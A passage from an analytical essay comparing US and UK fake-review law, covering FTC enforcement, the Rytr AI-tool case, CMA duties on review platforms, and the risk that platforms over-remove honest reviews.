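The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, began work on its fake-review rule in November 2022, and the rule took effect on 21 October 2024, according to the FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024). An advertising trade association objected that compliance might be expensive. Only 18 of its more than 700 members answered the association's first survey of compliance costs, and the hearing officer found too little evidence to say whether those costs would be minimal.

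Under the FTC's rule, a business may not write or sell fake reviews, or buy reviews that it knew or should have known were fake. NutraIngredients' *FTC announces Final Rule banning fake reviews and testimonials* (2024) reports that the ban includes AI-generated fakes. A real customer can still use AI to polish an honest review.

A separate provision covers the refund-for-review trade on Amazon. Businesses may not offer a reward on the condition that a review is positive or negative, even if they disclose it. This closes a gap, because many recruited reviewers do receive the product, and FTC staff say that someone who merely pretends to like a product hasn't misreported an experience, but a seller who pays only for a five-star review still breaks the rule.

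The rule makes brokers liable, but not ordinary consumers who accept money for five-star reviews. Only the government can enforce it, so competitors can't sue under it.

The rule also exempts websites that only host reviews. According to FTC staff, a shop isn't liable for fake reviews on its own site if it neither wrote nor bought them, and it has no duty to look for them. The exemption still applies if the shop invites customers to post reviews and calculates star ratings from them. The rule therefore gives platforms such as Amazon and Yelp almost no new reason to invest in detection.

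In January 2025 the FTC raised the maximum civil penalty from $51,744 to $53,088 per violation. That was still the limit in July 2026, according to *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts* in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations. The kettle seller in the earlier example made about $12.60 from each fake review. A one-in-4,200 chance of the maximum penalty would offset that profit on average, provided the seller could pay.

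### American enforcement

The FTC could already act against fake reviews under older law. It took action in 2017 against trampoline sellers who ran supposedly independent review sites, and later against NextMed, a telemedicine firm. The new rule mainly adds the threat of civil penalties.

The agency first publicly enforced the rule on 22 December 2025, when it sent warning letters to ten companies, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Issues Warning Letters for Violations of Consumer Reviews Rule*. The agency didn't name the companies. The letters aren't findings that the companies broke the law, but the FTC's *2025 Fake Review Warning Template* (2025) gives recipients five business days to describe what they will do to comply.

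In April 2026 the FTC announced a settlement with TruHeight, which sold supplements that supposedly made children taller. The agency alleged that employees had written several thousand five-star reviews on the company's website, that customers had received free or discounted products for five-star reviews, and that bots had posted comments from fake profiles. The final order set a $4 million judgment, but TruHeight and its two owners have to pay only $750,000 because, according to the FTC, they can't afford the rest.

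If there were 3,000 fake reviews and a court could count each as a violation, the maximum penalty would be about $159 million. The actual payment would work out to $250 per review. At that amount, the chance of a penalty would have to reach about one in 20 to wipe out the kettle seller's profit. The comparison is rough because the settlement also covered unsupported health claims. Much of the conduct may also have predated the rule, since the FTC alleged only that the reviews stayed up until "at least November 2024", a few weeks after the rule took effect.

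A second case followed on 11 May. Inside Privacy's *FTC and DOJ Continue Focus on Consumer Reviews Rule* describes a complaint by the Justice Department and Illinois against Premium Home Service, which allegedly posed as local repair firms but employed no technicians. According to the complaint, the owner, employees and relatives wrote reviews with photos of real people, and the company bought other reviews. The government is seeking civil penalties.

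Neither case is against a broker, although a broker's records can expose many buyers at once. Singapore's regulator, for example, reached 45 businesses through one supplier. With two cases and ten letters in two years, most sellers have little reason to expect a penalty.

### The Rytr case

The FTC has also tried to restrict a tool for writing reviews. In September 2024 it brought a case against Rytr, whose AI writing service included a "Testimonial & Review" feature. The agency alleged that the feature produced convincing reviews from very little input and that some subscribers had generated tens of thousands of them. According to Hogan Lovells' *In rare move FTC sets aside Rytr order for burdening AI innovation*, the agency argued the feature's "likely only use" was to help people deceive customers.

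The FTC argued that Rytr had supplied others with the means to deceive, according to JD Supra's *FTC Reopens and Vacates Prior Order Against AI Writing Tool Provider*. Rytr hadn't posted any reviews itself. In December 2024, without admitting liability, it accepted an order that banned it from offering any service that generates reviews. Two Republican commissioners dissented, including Andrew Ferguson, who later became the agency's chair.

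The FTC set the order aside on 22 December 2025, the same day it sent the ten warning letters. According to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*, the agency decided that the alleged conduct did not break the law and that the order burdened AI innovation, contrary to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025) reports that the agency objected to condemning a service "simply because it potentially could be used in a problematic manner".

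The agency had a point about legitimate uses, since honest customers also ask AI to help them write. But an order limited to bulk generation would have left those uses alone and targeted the suspicious one, because no customer has tens of thousands of experiences to review. The reversal probably has little effect on the cost of a fake review. General-purpose chatbots can write reviews too, and Reputifly's business suggests that credible accounts are harder to get than text. People who post or sell AI-written fakes remain liable under the rule.

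### The British duty to look for fakes

The UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 has applied to reviews since April 2025. Like the American rule, it bans writing, buying and selling fake reviews. It also requires businesses that publish reviews to take "reasonable and proportionate steps" to prevent and remove fake ones. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can decide without going to court that a company has broken the law, and can fine it up to 10% of its global turnover.

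The size of the maximum fine matters less if the CMA seldom investigates. A hypothetical review site with a turnover of £1 billion could be fined £100 million. If a better detector costs £4 million a year and cuts the annual chance of that fine from 6% to 1%, it saves £5 million a year in expected fines. If the chance was only 1% to begin with, the detector could save at most £1 million a year, and avoiding a fine would not be enough to justify the cost.

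Under the CMA's guidance, every publisher needs a clear policy against fake reviews and an assessment of how likely they are to appear. Where there is a risk, the publisher also needs ways to detect, investigate and respond to suspicious reviews, and it must regularly check whether these methods work.

The suggested methods, which resemble those that have worked best in research, include looking for networks of people who review the same businesses, sudden bursts of extreme ratings, and different reviewers posting from the same email or IP address. Publishers should consider keeping a suspicious review out of the star rating while they investigate. They shouldn't rely on users to catch fake reviews. This advice weakens Trustpilot's objection that test purchases had failed to attract complaints from real customers.

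The duty varies with the risk. A large marketplace whose sellers compete on ratings may need automated network analysis, while a shop that collects reviews only from its own confirmed customers may need much less. A shop that copies ratings from another site has to satisfy itself that the other site's checks are adequate. No publisher can use a lack of resources as its only excuse for doing too little.

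### What Google and Amazon promised

Google and Amazon gave the CMA formal undertakings in January and June 2025, after investigations that began under the previous law. Google's cover reviews of businesses and services on Search and Maps, but not products. According to the CMA, Google promised to:

- put prominent warnings on the profiles of UK businesses that boost their ratings with fakes, and stop those businesses from receiving new reviews
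- delete all of a repeat offender's reviews for at least six months
- ban people who repeatedly post fakes about UK businesses, wherever they live, and delete their reviews
- let users report offers of payment for reviews, including offers made in person.

Google has to report on its compliance for three years. It can't change the specific penalties for businesses during that time, and any later penalties must still be harsher for repeated or more serious offences.

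These promises can raise F without a court case. A restaurant that loses every review for six months may suffer more than one that pays a small fine. But deleting every review also removes the honest ones, and a rival could buy fake reviews for the restaurant to get it punished. Google would need good evidence of who ordered the fake reviews before applying the harshest penalties.

Amazon also agreed to improve its detection, make suspicious reviews easier to report and punish repeat offenders. The effect on the sellers in the Facebook study depends mostly on whether those penalties arrive before the extra sales end.

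### British enforcement so far

The CMA gave businesses a three-month grace period, then checked the websites of more than 100 and wrote to 54 about possible breaches. It later reported that 90% of the 54 had made changes. The CMA checked whether companies had published suitable policies, according to Freshfields (2025), so the changes may not have helped them catch more fake reviews.

In March 2026 the CMA opened its first formal fake-review cases under the Act (TLT, *CMA steps up its crackdown on fake and misleading reviews*, 2026). The table summarises the concerns in the CMA's *Fake and misleading reviews*. The CMA has not proved any of them.

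| Company | What the CMA is investigating |
|---|---|
| Autotrader and Feefo | Whether one-star reviews that Feefo moderated were missing from Autotrader's site and star ratings |
| Dignity | Whether the funeral company asked staff to write positive reviews |
| Just Eat | Whether its rating system inflated the scores of some restaurants and grocers |
| Pasta Evangelists | Whether it offered customers discounts for five-star reviews without disclosing this |

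On the turnover each company last reported, the maximum fine would be about £33 million for Dignity and £3.3 million for Pasta Evangelists.

The CMA expected to give an update in September 2026. In mid-October, Cochrane (2026) wrote in *Direct consumer enforcement* that all five investigations were continuing and promised an update "in the coming months". The CMA had imposed more than £11.8 million in consumer-law fines since April, but the settled cases Cochrane names concern pricing.

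None of the five investigations, as the CMA describes them, is about a site that failed to catch fake reviews supplied by brokers. The duty to look for such reviews, which is the most distinctive part of the British law, therefore remains largely untested.

### Cheats or hosts?

The two designs differ mainly in how they treat websites.

| | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Business that buys fakes | Liable if it knew or should have known | Liable |
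| Review broker | Liable | Liable |
| Site that publishes reviews | Exempt if it only hosts them | Must take reasonable and proportionate steps |
| Site where brokers advertise | No specific ban | Liable if it knows and allows it |
| Maximum penalty | $53,088 per violation | 10% of global turnover |

Penalties for buyers and brokers of fake reviews fall on the people who chose to cheat, and a regulator can impose them without judging how good a detector is. But the regulator has to find the cheats one at a time and prove what they did. A platform already has the account data and can act against thousands of sellers at once.

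This advantage is greatest when the broker is abroad. The FTC can declare a foreign broker liable but may have no practical way to collect a penalty, so it depends on reaching the businesses that buy the reviews. That works against an American dentist but much less well against an overseas seller with few assets in the United States. A platform can block the seller and the broker's accounts wherever they are. Google relies on this power when it promises to ban reviewers "regardless of their location". The power matters in cases like the Which? test, where nearly all the reviewers' Facebook profiles were from Bangladesh.

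Host liability also addresses a conflict of interest. Suppose a fake review of the $25 kettle leads to four extra sales on top of the recruit's own purchase. At an 8% commission, Amazon earns $10 from the five sales. It gains less if the customers would otherwise have bought another kettle on its site, and it could lose money if disappointed customers stop shopping there. The British Act gives Amazon a penalty to weigh against any gain, but the American rule does not.

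British law may also apply to Facebook or Telegram when brokers recruit there. The CMA gives the example of a social media site that knows traders are using it to sell fake reviews for other sites and allows this to continue. A site could try to avoid liability by not looking for such groups, but it could no longer claim ignorance if researchers or regulators reported them to it.

The British guidance also covers a practice that the American rule omits, in which sellers attach one product's good reviews to a different product. The CMA treats this as misleading if the products differ in ways that matter to customers. The FTC proposed a similar ban but dropped it in January 2024.

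One weakness of host liability is that the CMA can't easily tell a good detector from a bad one. A company can have a written policy, a risk assessment and a large moderation team and still miss most bought reviews. The guidance requires publishers to evaluate their own systems, so the CMA could ask large platforms to plant test fakes and report how many their systems caught and how quickly.

### Will platforms delete too many honest reviews?

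If a platform can be fined for missing fakes but loses little by deleting honest reviews, it will be tempted to delete anything doubtful. A simple model shows how strong this temptation could be. Let p be the chance that a review is fake, M the cost to the platform of leaving a fake up, and R the cost of removing an honest review. Removing the review is cheaper for the platform when

p > R / (R + M)

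If missing a fake review and removing an honest one are equally bad for a platform, it should remove reviews that are more than 50% likely to be fake. If the law makes missing a fake nine times as bad for the platform as removing an honest review, the cut-off falls to 10%. The platform would then delete some reviews that were almost 90% likely to be honest. Newcomers would probably suffer most, as they seem to on Yelp.

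British law reduces this risk in two ways. Publishers must take reasonable steps against fake reviews but don't have to catch every one, so a single miss shouldn't lead to a fine, although the CMA says that fakes on display may indicate inadequate checks. Suppressing genuine negative reviews is also illegal, which raises R. The CMA also tells publishers not to delay genuine reviews unreasonably, and its investigation of Autotrader and Feefo suggests that it takes missing negative reviews as seriously as fake positive ones.

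These safeguards make the objection much weaker than it would be against a fine for every missed fake. But wrongful deletions are harder to detect than missed fakes. A consumer group can buy 20 reviews and publish the ones a platform missed, while a customer whose honest review disappears may never find out why. The CMA should therefore ask platforms to have independent reviewers check a sample of removals.

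The American exemption avoids putting this pressure on hosts. The rule also bans groundless legal threats, intimidation and knowingly false public accusations meant to suppress reviews. A business that withholds negative reviews from its own site may not present the rest as all or most of the reviews customers submitted. But it can withhold a review that it "reasonably believes" is fake, and businesses have an obvious motive to believe that negative reviews are fake. The rule doesn't ban paying customers to remove negative reviews, although FTC staff warn that doing so may break older law.

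### Has the number of fakes fallen?

No published measurement compares the volume of fake reviews before and after either law took effect. The CMA cites a claim from a company called Truth Engine that up to 50% of online reviews are fake, but a single upper figure can't show a trend.

Trustpilot's removals rose sharply in 2025, the year the British Act took effect, but removal counts don't show whether people posted more fake reviews or fewer. Osborne found that the trade in fake Amazon and Google reviews was still operating openly in October 2026, so the laws have not ended it, though it could have shrunk a good deal and still be easy to find.

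The British government could get a better answer by repeating the study that Alma Economics did for it before the Act, using the same method on the same sites, though AI-written fakes might make the old classifier less accurate. Regulators could also track brokers' prices. Which? paid £5.40 per Google review in 2021, and a large increase since then would suggest that reviews had become harder or riskier for brokers to supply.

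### Why no similar ban covers false news

Fake-review laws cover a narrow kind of commercial falsehood. A court can use receipts, payments and messages to decide whether a reviewer ate at a restaurant, without deciding whether the food was good. American courts also hold that the First Amendment, which guarantees freedom of speech, does not protect false or misleading advertising.

American law protects political falsehoods much more than fake reviews. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals, and most of the justices rejected the idea that a statement loses all protection just because it is false. Governments can still punish harmful falsehoods such as fraud and defamation. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act (1996) shields American platforms from most liability for what their users post.

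The FTC's rule is also limited to commerce. It bans fake followers and likes only when people use them to misrepresent their influence "for a commercial purpose", so it probably doesn't cover a candidate who buys followers to look popular with voters.

Britain also protects political speech, through the European Convention on Human Rights, but allows somewhat more regulation. The Online Safety Act 2023 makes it a crime to send a message the sender knows is false, intending to cause non-trivial psychological or physical harm. The offence exempts recognised news publishers and doesn't cover people who sincerely believe a false story.

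A general ban on fake news would require someone to decide what is true, often before the facts are clear and sometimes when the claim is about the government itself. Fining platforms for falsehoods they miss would make over-removal a worse problem for news than it is for reviews. Many early reports about an election or an epidemic are uncertain, and a platform that deleted everything with more than a 10% chance of being false would remove many accurate ones.
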